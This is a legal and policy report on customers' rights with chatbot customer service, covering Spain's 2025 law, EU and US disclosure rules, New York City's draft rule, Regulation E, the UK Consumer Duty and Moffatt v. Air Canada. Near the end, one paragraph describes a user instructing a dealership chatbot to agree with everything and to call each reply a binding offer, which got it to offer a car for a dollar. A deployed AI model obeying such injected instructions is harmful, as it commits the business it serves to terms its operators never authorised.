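Spain has gone much further than EU law. Its customer service law, published in the official gazette, the BOE, as *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025), formally took effect on 28 December 2025. But companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026). In early December 2026, Spanish customers therefore cannot yet hold companies to the new standards, which become binding four days before California's law takes effect.

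The law covers providers of basic services, which are water, gas and electricity, passenger transport, post, electronic communications and financial services. It also covers other companies based on their size. Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela* gives the thresholds as an average of at least 250 employees, annual turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. California's revenue threshold is about ten times the turnover threshold here.

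Spain's customer service law applies to activity in Spain wherever the company is established. According to the consultancy Management Solutions, it protects people who have received an offer or are within a guarantee period, as well as those with a current contract. That is broader than California's test, which is based on the account address. Cuatrecasas' *Publicación de la Ley de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela* (2025) explains that industry-specific rules take precedence over the law, so customers of a bank or phone company may have to look to those rules first.

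Companies may still use automated agents, but not as the only form of customer service. A customer who starts with a machine must be able to ask for a person. This rule is better than a ban on chatbots because customers with simple questions can still get quick answers, as they did in the Taobao experiment.

The target for phone calls is that companies answer 95 percent of requests for personal attention in less than three minutes on average. This does not give any individual caller a right to reach a person within three minutes, although headlines tend to describe it that way. The target can also be read in two ways because it combines a percentage with an average. Suppose 100 people call, of whom 60 wait one minute, 35 wait five minutes, and five wait half an hour. The company fails if 95 callers must each get through within three minutes, since only 60 did. It passes if the average wait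 for the fastest 95 must be under three minutes, since their average is about two and a half.

The looser reading lets companies offset long waits at busy times, such as Monday mornings, with short waits on quiet afternoons. Meeting the target still takes far more phone staff than California's appointment option does.

Spain also generally requires companies to resolve a complaint within 15 working days. Neither AB 1609 nor the Consumer Rights Directive has such a deadline.

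### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and apply directly in every member state, without national laws to carry it out. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, and it would apply only 12 months after it entered into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). So it is unlikely to help any customer before 2028.

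Public information is mixed on whether the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act covers contact with a human. *EU-Kommission stellt Digitalgesetz vor* (Bergt, 2026), an article in the German newspaper taz, has a headline promising less deception and "more human service", which suggests that the proposal includes some rule on the subject. But the Commission's own introduction, *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), lists the main subjects as manipulative design, influencer marketing, unfair personalisation, addictive design, pricing and contract terms, along with some "horizontal measures", and does not mention human contact among them. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) also introduces the proposal as a measure against subscription traps and other manipulative tricks. A headline is weak evidence for a right to reach a person, and it would be premature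 to plan on one before it is clear which companies would owe it and how soon they would have to answer.

Article 10 of the proposal could matter more to people stuck with a chatbot. It would prohibit any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act already bans manipulative design, but only on online platforms, whereas Article 10 would cover an ordinary shop's website. It would seem to apply to a retailer that hid the route to a human agent so that people would give up on refunds, but it would be much harder to use against a chatbot that simply worked badly.

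Customers can already make a version of this argument under the present directive on unfair practices. When authorities and courts judge whether a trader has behaved aggressively, they must consider any "onerous or disproportionate non-contractual barriers" to consumers' use of their contractual rights. Making customers go through an endless chat to get a refund fits that description fairly well. The proposal for the new act keeps the substance of these rules.

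### One customer stuck in a retailer's chatbot

A hypothetical customer in Seville buys a €900 washing machine from a large online retailer, and it stops working after six weeks. On 10 December 2026 she opens the retailer's chat, and the chatbot replies that the 30-day return period has ended. She explains that the machine is broken and gets the same reply twice more. When she asks to speak to a person, the chatbot offers her a link to the returns policy.

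Under EU law, the retailer does not have to transfer her, but it must provide a telephone number and an email address that let her contact it quickly and efficiently. Her best step is therefore to leave the chat and use those. If the number leads to a voice bot that also treats her broken machine as a late return, she can use the test from the Amazon ruling to argue that the retailer has breached Spain's version of Article 6(1)(c). A Spanish court would have to decide whether a channel that cannot register a fault is efficient. If she had bought the machine from a separate seller on a marketplace, she could also demand a way to contact the marketplace that is not purely automated.

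The directive behind the "shoppers" headlines does not help a customer with a broken washing machine, because a washing machine is not a financial service. If she had paid in instalments through a lender, she could have asked to speak to a person at the lender before she signed. After signing, she would need a justified case, such as not understanding whether she must keep paying for the machine. The lender's employee could explain the credit agreement but could not order a repair.

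Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not help her either, because the chatbot has applied the wrong policy to her question and no one has yet decided a claim for repair. If she filed a claim and software rejected it because her account resembled a fraudster's, she could ask for a person to review the rejection. She would have to persuade the retailer that €900 is a significant loss to her, and she might wait a month for the answer.

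From 28 December, she can ask for a person and the retailer cannot leave her with the chatbot alone, because it is large enough to fall under Spain's new law. If she phones, she may still wait more than three minutes, because the three-minute target applies to the retailer's calls as a whole. A customer with the same machine and chatbot in a country without such a law would still have only the phone number and the email address.

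A customer with a faulty product may not need a conversation. EU law makes sellers responsible for faulty goods for at least two years, whatever their return period, and Spain has extended this to three. An email that describes the fault and asks for a free repair or replacement creates a dated record of the claim, even if software reads it first.

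## Duties to disclose the machine and to give help that works

Many laws now require a notice that a chatbot is an AI system. Far fewer require the chatbot to give help that works, and neither duty gives a customer the right to reach a person. A notice would not have helped the customer in Seville, because the retailer's chatbot would still have treated her broken washing machine as a late return.

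A company can meet a disclosure duty with one sentence at the top of the chat window. Giving adequate help is harder because it depends on which requests the software can interpret and which records it can reach, and the company has to keep checking both. Most of the customers whose complaints the CFPB quoted in 2023 clearly knew they were dealing with software, so they would have learned nothing new from a notice. But a fluent bot with a human name may fully solve a customer's problem and still mislead her into thinking that a person did it.

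By October 2026 legislators in 37 American states had introduced more than 120 bills on chatbots, according to a count that Sundaram cites. The laws that passed mainly protect children and require bots to disclose that they are not human, and few if any deal specifically with customer service.

### When a company must admit to using a machine

Maine has the most direct American test for customer service. Since September 2025, a business there must give clear and conspicuous notice if it uses a chatbot in trade with consumers in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing they are dealing with a human. The test depends on the impression the chat creates, regardless of the business's intent. A chat agent called Emma who "just needs a moment to check with the team" would probably require notice, but a menu that asks callers to press 1 for billing would not.

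California uses a similar test in its 2025 law on companion chatbots, but that law excludes bots used only for customer service. Service bots fall under a law in force since 2019, which bans using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law rarely helps a customer with a complaint, because a prosecutor has to show intent and refusing a refund is not a sale. Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires a business that uses generative AI with consumers to disclose that use when a customer clearly asks. Only people in licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked, and only in high-risk exchanges.

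Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots and other AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act left this date unchanged. The duty does not apply if the use of AI is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The provider is usually the software vendor, but a bank that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own name can count as the provider.

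| Law | When the customer must be told | Scripted phone menus |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | When a reasonable consumer might otherwise be misled | Covered, though few would mislead anyone |
| California (2019 law) | When the operator would otherwise be deceiving her to make a sale or influence a vote | Not covered |
| Utah | When she clearly asks | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | At the start, unless it is obvious | Generally not covered, because fixed rules are not AI |
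| New York City (proposed) | At the start | Covered |

Maine and the EU both make the duty to disclose depend on what an ordinary person would realise, which will change over time. As models write more like people, fewer bots will be obvious from their style. Customers may also start to assume that every chat window is a bot, and companies could then argue that no notice is necessary. A flat rule like New York City's avoids that argument at almost no cost to the company.

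S7263, a bill in the New York State legislature, would require a notice disclosing the chatbot, written in the language the chatbot is using and in type at least as large as any other text on the page, according to LexBlog. It would also let individuals sue.

### What disclosure does to customers

Companies have a commercial reason not to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues analysed a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said what it was before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80 percent. Customers became curt and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its sales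 script was as effective as that of the undisclosed chatbots.

The experiment concerned unsolicited sales calls, and people have since become much more used to talking to software. The same notice would probably have a smaller effect on someone who has opened a chat to track a parcel. The experiment still shows why a voluntary standard would be weak, since a company that disclosed early would have lost most of its sales to a competitor that did not.

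A company's incentive to hide its chatbot may reverse when the chatbot fails. In *Trust me, I'm a bot* (2022), Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt asked people to respond to service scenarios. When the service mattered a great deal to the customer, disclosing the chatbot reduced trust, which in turn reduced the intention to stay with the company. But when the chatbot could not solve the problem, customers who knew it was a chatbot were more willing to stay than those who did not, apparently because they expected less of a machine. If real customers behave the same way, a company with a poor chatbot gains by disclosing it, and a disclosure law puts no pressure on that company to improve the chatbot.

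Disclosure still has practical uses. A customer who knows she is talking to software can phrase her request more simply, check an important answer before relying on it, or ask for a human agent. Disclosure would also make complaint records more accurate, because consumers would know whether their complaint was about software or a person.

### New York City's proposed rule

On 20 October 2026, DCWP, the city's consumer agency, proposed a rule that combines a disclosure duty with a standard for the help itself. It would apply to companies doing business in the city, wherever they are based, and would cover any customer service system in which technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* that coverage depends on how much of the communication technology handles, not on whether the product is called AI, so old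 phone menus are included.

New York City's draft rules would make it a deceptive practice to use an automated customer service system without clearly telling consumers at the start that they are not dealing with a human, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. Systems would also have to help in a "reasonable and timely manner". A business that promises customer service would be acting deceptively and unconscionably if it repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that do not address their problem, or gave them unresponsive, irrelevant or wrong information.

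The word "unconscionable" matters because DCWP cannot challenge an unconscionable practice, unlike a deceptive one, until it has made a rule about it, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) explains. The city's consumer law bans both kinds of practice, but a chatbot that gives useless answers without saying anything false is hard to call deceptive. DCWP argues that a customer who pays for a defective product and cannot get a refund has received far less than she paid for, and the city's law treats such a gross disparity as unconscionable. A bill introduced on 12 November, the UNCAP Act, would let DCWP act against unconscionable practices without making a rule first.

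As Brinsa explains, under the draft DCWP would presume a breach wherever an automated system gives customers no route to a human agent, but the business could try to prove otherwise. A shop whose bot only gives opening hours might succeed. This is softer than the news coverage suggested. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* (Gold, 2026) reported that businesses would have to connect people to a human agent quickly if a chatbot could not fulfil their requests.

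The standard route to a person is a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent". This puts the customer in a queue and gives her an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business may instead offer one of the seven alternatives that Brinsa lists: its staffed hours, a promise to call back within a stated time, or contact by email, text, live chat, web form or phone number.

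These alternatives vary widely in value. A callback with a stated timeframe is at least a commitment the customer can hold the company to, whereas a list of office hours leaves her without help until the next morning. The condition for using them may also allow a company that employs too few people to offer an email address instead, because its queue will be unreasonably long. DCWP could close this loophole by excusing only queues that the company could not have foreseen.

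Businesses would also have to compile figures at least once a year, including how many automated contacts were resolved without a transfer to a person and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second figure is a check on the first, because a customer who comes back within three days probably did not have her problem solved. It doesn't count people who gave up or believed a wrong answer. According to the summary on Brinsa's website, Chatbots Behaving Badly, the logs would separate customers who reached a person from those who only joined a queue or received an alternative, but would not record whether the person solved the customer's problem.

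Besides the research by Protect Borrowers and Columbia, DCWP cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which customers who used a chatbot got 58 percent of returns and cancellations resolved but only 17 percent of billing disputes. The survey predates most of today's language models, so these rates are out of date. The gap between them will probably last longer, because a billing dispute requires somebody to investigate and perhaps to pay.

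### Comments on the draft and its status

DCWP scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. Written comments close on 18 December, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026). The rule is therefore still a proposal in early December, and no company has to follow it.

One anonymous commenter wanted less than the draft offers. When returning a missed call from a pharmacy, the commenter had to shout at an AI phone system for more than four minutes to leave a message, and would rather have sat in a traffic jam for three hours. Brinsa reports that the commenter asked only for a voicemail inbox, not a direct line to a human. The callback option, if the pharmacy chose it, would address that complaint more cheaply than a right to speak to someone within 15 minutes.

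The business case against DCWP's rule has to be inferred from objections to other legislation. In October, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected to separate AI bills before the City Council. According to Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, the bills' definitions could cover ordinary customer service tools that pose none of the risks of the most powerful AI systems. That objection is weak against DCWP's rule, because a crude phone menu can trap a customer as effectively as an advanced model can. The Chamber's complaint that companies cannot plan for undefined standards is much stronger here, because DCWP's draft depends on the words "reasonable", "unreasonably" and "repeatedly", and two careful lawyers could disagree about what each requires.

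DCWP's recent record suggests that the proposed customer service rule may not change much. The agency proposed its "click-to-cancel" rule on subscriptions on 25 March 2026 and adopted it largely unchanged on 10 July, effective 1 October, according to National Law Review's *NYC Finalizes Click-to-Cancel and Hotel Junk Fees Rules* (2026). At the same pace, the customer service rule would take effect in late April 2027. DCWP's commissioner, Samuel Levine, said the timing depends on how many comments arrive and promised a transition period after that. Companies that broke the rule would owe fines as well as restitution to the customers they harmed.

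### A bot that is right nine times in ten

Suppose a retailer's bot answers 10,000 customers a month, taking two seconds for each, and gets 90 percent of the answers right. Whether this help is "reasonable" depends on facts that the accuracy rate leaves out.

One of them is whether the errors are random. If a bot has a one in ten chance of going wrong each time a customer asks, then out of 10,000 customers, 1,000 get a wrong first answer, 100 get two in a row and only ten get three. But software tends to fail on the same question every time. If a second bot fails 1,000 of the 10,000 because it does not understand their problem, all 1,000 will get a third wrong answer if they keep asking. The two bots are equally accurate on first answers, but the second puts a hundred times as many people in a doom loop. DCWP's word "repeatedly" fits the second bot well and hardly applies to the first, at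 least if it refers to each customer's experience.

If it refers to the company's conduct as a whole, a thousand wrong answers a month count as repeated. The case would then depend on the word "unreasonably", and the retailer could point out that its human agents make mistakes too. If those agents are also right nine times in ten, it is hard to see why the bot should be held to a higher standard.

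The kind of problem also matters. Of the 10,000 customers, 8,500 might ask about deliveries and opening hours and all get correct answers, while 1,500 dispute a charge and only 500 of them get correct answers. The average is still 90 percent, but the bot fails two out of three customers who dispute a charge. The Gartner figures in DCWP's justification suggest that this pattern is more realistic than an even spread of errors. It would therefore be sensible to read "reasonable" as setting a separate standard for each type of request, with a higher standard where a mistake does more harm.

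The retailer can reduce its legal risk without improving the bot's answers. If pressing 0 reaches a human after the first bad answer, few customers will get a second. But this protects only customers who can tell that the answer is bad. If the bot wrongly tells a customer that her refund deadline has passed and she believes it, she has no reason to press 0.

New York State has prohibited unfair practices in general since February 2026. New York General Business Law's *Unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts and practices unlawful* (2026) uses essentially the federal test, under which benefits to consumers can outweigh an injury. The retailer would argue that 9,000 quick answers outweigh 1,000 bad ones. That is a fair argument for having the bot but a poor one for blocking access to a human, because customers could still get all 9,000 quick answers if the retailer offered a "Press 0" option.

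### Reporting an unauthorised transfer to a bank's chatbot

American law already sets a deadline for banks to investigate reported errors in electronic transfers, and it applies whether or not software takes the report. If a customer types into her bank's chat, "Someone sent $1,200 from my account and it wasn't me," Regulation E gives the bank ten business days to investigate from the day it receives her notice.

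A notice must let the bank identify the customer and her account, and it must explain why she believes there is an error. As far as possible, it should also give the type, date and amount. She does not have to use the word "dispute" or fill in a particular form. If she is logged in and the transfer is visible in her account, her one sentence probably gives the bank everything it needs. The bank then has until 21 December to decide whether the transfer was unauthorised. It can usually take up to 45 days, until 21 January, if it provisionally credits the money to her by 21 December. Once it finds an error, it has one business day to correct it.

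Suppose the bot misreads the message and replies with advice on choosing a strong password. No human agent sees the message, and no investigation begins. Regulation E does not mention chatbots, but it does not postpone the deadline until the bank's software correctly interprets the message. Its separate provisions on how much of a loss the customer must bear treat notice as given once she has taken the steps reasonably necessary to inform the bank, "whether or not a particular employee or agent" actually receives the information. A court would probably take the same approach to the investigation deadline, since otherwise a bank could delay its duties by using a bot that is worse at interpreting messages.

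The bank's best defence is the official commentary on the regulation, which lets it require customers to report errors at a particular phone number or address, provided it has reasonable procedures for referring people who try another way. A bot that replies "Please call our fraud line" and gives the number would satisfy this even if it could do nothing else, but one that offers password tips instead would not.

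If the chat counts as notice, the bank will break the law on 21 December without knowing it. The customer can sue for her losses, additional damages of $100 to $1,000 and her legal costs. A court can triple her damages if the bank failed to credit the money in time and either did not investigate in good faith or had no reasonable basis for believing the account was correct. The bank can escape liability for an unintentional mistake only if it had procedures reasonably designed to prevent such mistakes. A bank that never tests whether its bot recognises reports of fraud would struggle to prove it had them.

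The customer also takes a risk, because she must report the transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it. If she treats the password advice as the bank's answer and a court later decides that her chat was not a valid notice, she may have lost her right to an investigation. She could also be liable for any transfers the thief makes after the 60 days that an earlier report would have prevented. Her safest course is to save the chat and phone the bank.

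A credit card customer who reports a problem only to the bot has less protection. To start the formal process for a billing error, she must normally send written notice to the address the card company specifies, and an electronic message counts only if the company has agreed to accept notices that way. She is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use either way, so she is unlikely to lose much on a stolen card, but the company's deadlines for resolving other billing errors may never start.

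The CFPB has withdrawn much of its guidance since 2025. These duties survive because they rest on statutes and binding regulations.

### The British duty to deliver good outcomes

British financial firms face a much broader standard. Their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), introduced the Consumer Duty in July 2023. Under it, a firm must "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers", avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and give them support that meets their needs, including the needs of vulnerable people. It may not put unreasonable barriers in the way of someone who wants to complain, switch or claim.

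The Duty does not require a human agent or set a maximum wait, so a British bank could in principle serve customers almost entirely through software if they got good results. But the Duty does require firms to monitor the outcomes customers receive and to act when some groups do worse. If a bank's bot misses one fraud report in ten, the bank has to find that out and fix it. An American bank can comply with Regulation E without ever calculating how often its bot misses fraud reports, provided that it catches the missed reports in some other way.

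Customers cannot sue a firm for breaching the Duty itself, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which considers the FCA's rules when it decides what is fair. The system therefore relies heavily on the FCA, which can demand data from firms before anyone has complained.

Shops and most other businesses fall outside the Duty and under general consumer law, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the CMA tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company built it. It advises them to be open about using AI, set the agent up to respect consumers' rights, monitor its performance and correct problems quickly. The guidance creates no new duties. A retailer whose bot tells customers that they cannot return faulty goods is already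 misleading them, and the guidance mainly removes the excuse that the retailer did not realise it was responsible for what the bot said.

### Time limits and outcome standards

The difference between these approaches shows up when a bank's bot fails to recognise one fraud report in ten.

| Standard | Is the missed report a breach? |
|---|---|
| AB 1609's limits on waiting for a person | No, if the customer could ask for a person and the bank made a good faith effort to provide one |
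| New York City's draft | Only if the failures are repeated and unreasonable |
| UK Consumer Duty | Probably, if the bank could have foreseen the failure and did not act |
| Regulation E's deadline for investigating | Yes, once the deadline passes, if the report was valid and the bank has no defence |

Limits on waiting times are easy to check, and a customer does not have to prove that the bot's answers were bad. But they protect only customers who ask for a human, so they do not help the customer who accepted the password advice. A company can also meet them with human agents who have no power to return her money.

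Outcome standards cover both of those failures, and they do not force a company to staff a phone line that a good bot has made unnecessary. Their weakness is that the evidence is in the company's own logs. A customer who gets a bad answer cannot tell whether it was a rare mistake or one of a thousand that month. Outcome standards therefore suit a regulator like the FCA, which supervises a known list of firms and can ask for their data, better than a city agency responsible for every kind of business. DCWP's annual counts are an attempt to narrow that gap, but they would be more useful if they recorded whether customers got their money back.

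Regulation E avoids much of this trade-off because it sets a deadline for a result. The bank must investigate and decide in time, but it can use people, software or both. This is a better model than either a 15-minute wait or a general duty to be reasonable, but it works only where the law can define the result in advance, as it can for a disputed payment, an undelivered order or a request to cancel. For a question such as whether an insurance policy covers a new job, a general standard of adequate help, with a person available on request, is probably the best a legislature can do.

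Deadlines also depend on proof of when the customer reported the problem. If the bank keeps the only copy of the chat, it has an advantage in a dispute about what she typed on 7 December. Requiring the bank to send her a dated transcript at the end of every chat would cost it almost nothing.

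## Who is liable when a chatbot gives a wrong answer

A company is usually liable for its chatbot's wrong answers, just as it is for an employee's. But to get compensation, a customer must normally prove what the chatbot wrote, that she reasonably believed it, and that she lost money as a result. Few customers take such claims to court. In the best-known decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded a passenger 812.02 Canadian dollars.

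### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept such claims after travel. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and a representative estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way. Nothing in the evidence suggests the representative mentioned the rule against claims after travel.

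Moffatt paid full price for both flights, applied for the reduction on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay. It later argued that it had offered a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, which Moffatt had not accepted.

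Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal without a lawyer. The tribunal operates online and handles certain claims of up to $5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Moffatt did not name a legal ground, so the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. This is a civil wrong in which someone suffers a loss by reasonably relying on a false statement made without due care.

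The first element is a duty of care. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt this duty because it was selling Moffatt a service. The airline therefore had to take reasonable care that what it told customers was accurate and not misleading. Someone who asked the same chatbot about fares for a school essay would have found this element harder to prove.

The statement must also be untrue, inaccurate or misleading. This was hardly in dispute, because the airline's web page contradicted the chatbot and the airline's representative had already conceded the point.

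The decision is weakest on the third element, lack of reasonable care. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Rivers found a lack of care because the airline had not explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Those are good reasons for a customer to believe the chatbot, but they are not evidence of how carefully the airline built or tested it. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman regrets this gap and suggests that Air Canada might have described the chatbot's training and testing, and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent.

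That defence could work for a company whose chatbot runs on a language model, since even a well-tested model will sometimes give a wrong answer. But a company that has measured its chatbot's errors knows that some customers will be told something false about their rights. A court could reasonably expect the company to use fixed, approved text for questions such as refund deadlines, where a mistake is costly and the right answer is short.

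Reliance must also be reasonable, and Rivers found that it was, because Moffatt had no way of knowing that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. Moffatt's conduct supported this, since he asked about the discount before booking and applied for it within a week.

The last element is loss. Moffatt asked for $880, the full price with taxes minus $380 per flight. Rivers accepted $380 as the reduced fare because the airline offered no evidence of a different bereavement fare, and he assumed that any such evidence would not have helped the airline. He then added taxes and airport charges to that fare, since Moffatt would have had to pay them anyway.

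| Canadian dollars | Flight out | Flight home | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | 794.98 | 845.38 | 1,640.36 |
| Reduced fare with taxes and charges | 464.23 | 505.25 | 969.48 |
| Difference | 330.75 | 340.13 | 670.88 |

The tribunal awarded only $650.88, which is $20 too little, because its decision contains two $10 errors. It understates the total price paid, at $1,630.36, and overstates the reduced fare for the flight out, at $474.23. The components it lists add up to the amounts in the table. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

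### The airline's defence and the limits of the decision

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all information on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot.

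The phrase about a separate legal entity is the tribunal's paraphrase of Air Canada's argument, though commentators often attribute it to the airline, as the Canadian law firm McMillan does in *A Word of Caution*. The airline's own wording resembles a standard clause in airline contracts that bars any agent, servant or representative from changing the terms of carriage. If Air Canada meant to rely on such a clause, it did so badly, because it never gave the tribunal the relevant part of its tariff, the document that contains its terms. The clause might not have helped anyway, because Moffatt's successful claim was that the chatbot had misled a customer, which can be true even if the chatbot had no power to change the contract.

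The idea that companies are responsible for what their machines do is much older than customer service chatbots. Sookman cites a 1972 decision in which an American appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal made by its computer, reasoning that if a computer "does not think like a man, it is man's fault". Courts in British Columbia and Hong Kong have since treated software as a tool of whoever uses it, partly reasoning that the programming carries out the user's intention. That reasoning is weaker for a language model, because nobody at the company chose the words of its reply. But the company chose to let the model answer its customers, and if it were not responsible, the loss would fall on a customer who had no part in that choice.

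*Moffatt* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, acknowledges that it is not a court decision, and it does not bind any court. An employee represented the airline, Moffatt had no lawyer, and Rivers decided the case on documents alone. A better-prepared airline would have supplied its tariff and evidence that it had tested the chatbot.

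The tribunal also made no finding about the technology. Business Law Today describes an "AI chatbot", but McMillan points out that the software may have returned scripted replies to keywords, so the error could have come from an outdated script. In an update to his article, Sookman cites a Canadian Bar Association report that Air Canada had not used AI to develop the chatbot, and concludes that, if so, the case offers no insight into liability for AI chatbots. That goes a little too far, because the tribunal's reasoning about the website applies whatever software wrote the answer. Its reasoning about care is harder to apply to AI, because a model can misstate a policy that the company has kept up to date, whereas leaving an outdated sentence in a script is an ordinary mistake by the company.

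### Where liability might end

If Air Canada had printed a warning beside the chatbot's answer that the assistant can make mistakes, it would have helped the airline somewhat. But customers cannot tell from a general warning which answer is wrong, and such a warning is hard to reconcile with inviting them to ask the chatbot about fares. A specific sentence such as "You must apply before you travel" would have helped much more, because a customer who saw it beside the chatbot's answer would have had to ask which was right. McMillan recommends disclaimers but warns that they may not fully protect a company.

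Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about a service becomes part of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. But the trader can qualify the statement on the same occasion. A clear warning in the chat could therefore qualify a chatbot's answer, while a clause in terms and conditions that the consumer never opened probably would not.

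In May 2025, a judge in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The judge gave considerable weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors, and ruled for the company partly because those warnings meant a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, and because the journalist had not believed it. A retailer would struggle to use this ruling, because customers reasonably expect its chatbot to be right about the retailer's own rules, whereas ChatGPT was answering a question about a stranger's lawsuit.

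A customer who coaxes a chatbot into an absurd promise has a very weak legal claim. In December 2023 Chris Bakke instructed the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything he wrote and to call each reply a legally binding offer. It then agreed to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar. Bakke did not get the car, and no court considered the matter. He could hardly have shown that he reasonably relied on a statement he had dictated, and a contract claim would probably have failed too, because no sensible buyer would think the dealership meant the offer.

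Singapore's courts dealt with a similar problem in *Digilandmall*, in which six people ordered more than 1,600 laser printers from a website that had mistakenly priced them at 66 Singapore dollars instead of 3,854. The courts let the seller refuse delivery because the buyers knew or suspected that the price was a mistake. A customer who talks a chatbot into a 15 percent discount is in a much better position, because shops often give such discounts and haggling with a seller's representative is not trickery.

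A customer may also later have reason to doubt an answer they first found reliable. Moffatt bought the flight home five days after the flight out. If a human agent had explained the real rule between the two purchases, Moffatt could still have claimed the $330.75 difference for the first flight, but probably not the difference for the second. A court could also reduce the award because the customer was careless, without rejecting the claim. It would expect a travel agent who books bereavement fares every week to notice the error.

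Negligent misrepresentation will rarely help a customer who loses only time to a wrong answer. Suppose a chatbot sends her to the wrong refund form twice, and she loses an afternoon before getting all her money back. Courts seldom award damages for ordinary inconvenience, and Moffatt received nothing for months of emails. Many of the customers whose complaints the CFPB quoted in 2023 described circular answers and hours of waiting, so much of the harm in those complaints falls outside this part of the law. A statute can fill the gap by guaranteeing a minimum award to a customer who wins in court. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, does this for customers who sue their bank over a mishandled dispute.

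Without a transcript, it is harder for a customer to prove what a chatbot said. Moffatt had to show only that the claim was more likely true than not, and a screenshot was enough to establish the chatbot's words. Without it, the tribunal would have had to rely on Moffatt's memory, because the airline had planned to update the chatbot, which might then no longer have repeated the mistake. A scripted chatbot will give the same wrong answer until someone updates it, but a language model may give the right answer when asked again, which would make an honest customer look mistaken.

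The company often has a log of the chat, and a customer can ask for it. In the European Union, the GDPR gives her a right to a copy of her personal data, which should normally include both sides of the chat. If a company in a case like *Moffatt* had a log and failed to produce it, the tribunal could assume that the log would have hurt the company, as it did with the missing evidence about fares. But the customer would first need a believable account of what the chatbot told her, so taking a screenshot is much easier than relying on the company's log.

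### What contract law adds

Negligent misrepresentation compensates a customer for what she lost by being misled, while contract law can give her what the company promised. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a $1,200 laptop comes with a $200 rebate that does not exist, and she would have bought it at full price anyway. She lost nothing by believing the chatbot, so a claim for negligent misrepresentation fails. But if the promise became part of the contract, the company owes her $200.

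In Moffatt's case the two approaches give about the same figure, because the bereavement fare was real. If the chatbot had explained the rule correctly, Moffatt could have asked for the reduced fare before flying. If the chatbot had invented the fare, the loss would have been much harder to calculate, since with a correct answer Moffatt would either have paid full price or stayed at home.

To enforce a chatbot's promise, a customer normally has to show that it was definite, that a reasonable person would have taken it seriously, and that she agreed to buy on that basis. The last point often depends on whether the chatbot made the promise before the sale. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a promise after the sale to extend the return period may not bind the shop, because the customer has given nothing in exchange for it. She would then have to argue that the shop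 cannot fairly break the promise after she relied on it, for instance by waiting until the ordinary return period had ended.

The shop may argue that the chatbot had no authority to change prices. This argument is weak if the shop put the chatbot on its sales page to discuss prices, because customers may rely on the authority a representative appears to have. Mistake is a better defence, but in common-law countries it generally requires that the customer knew about the error or that it was so obvious she must have known.

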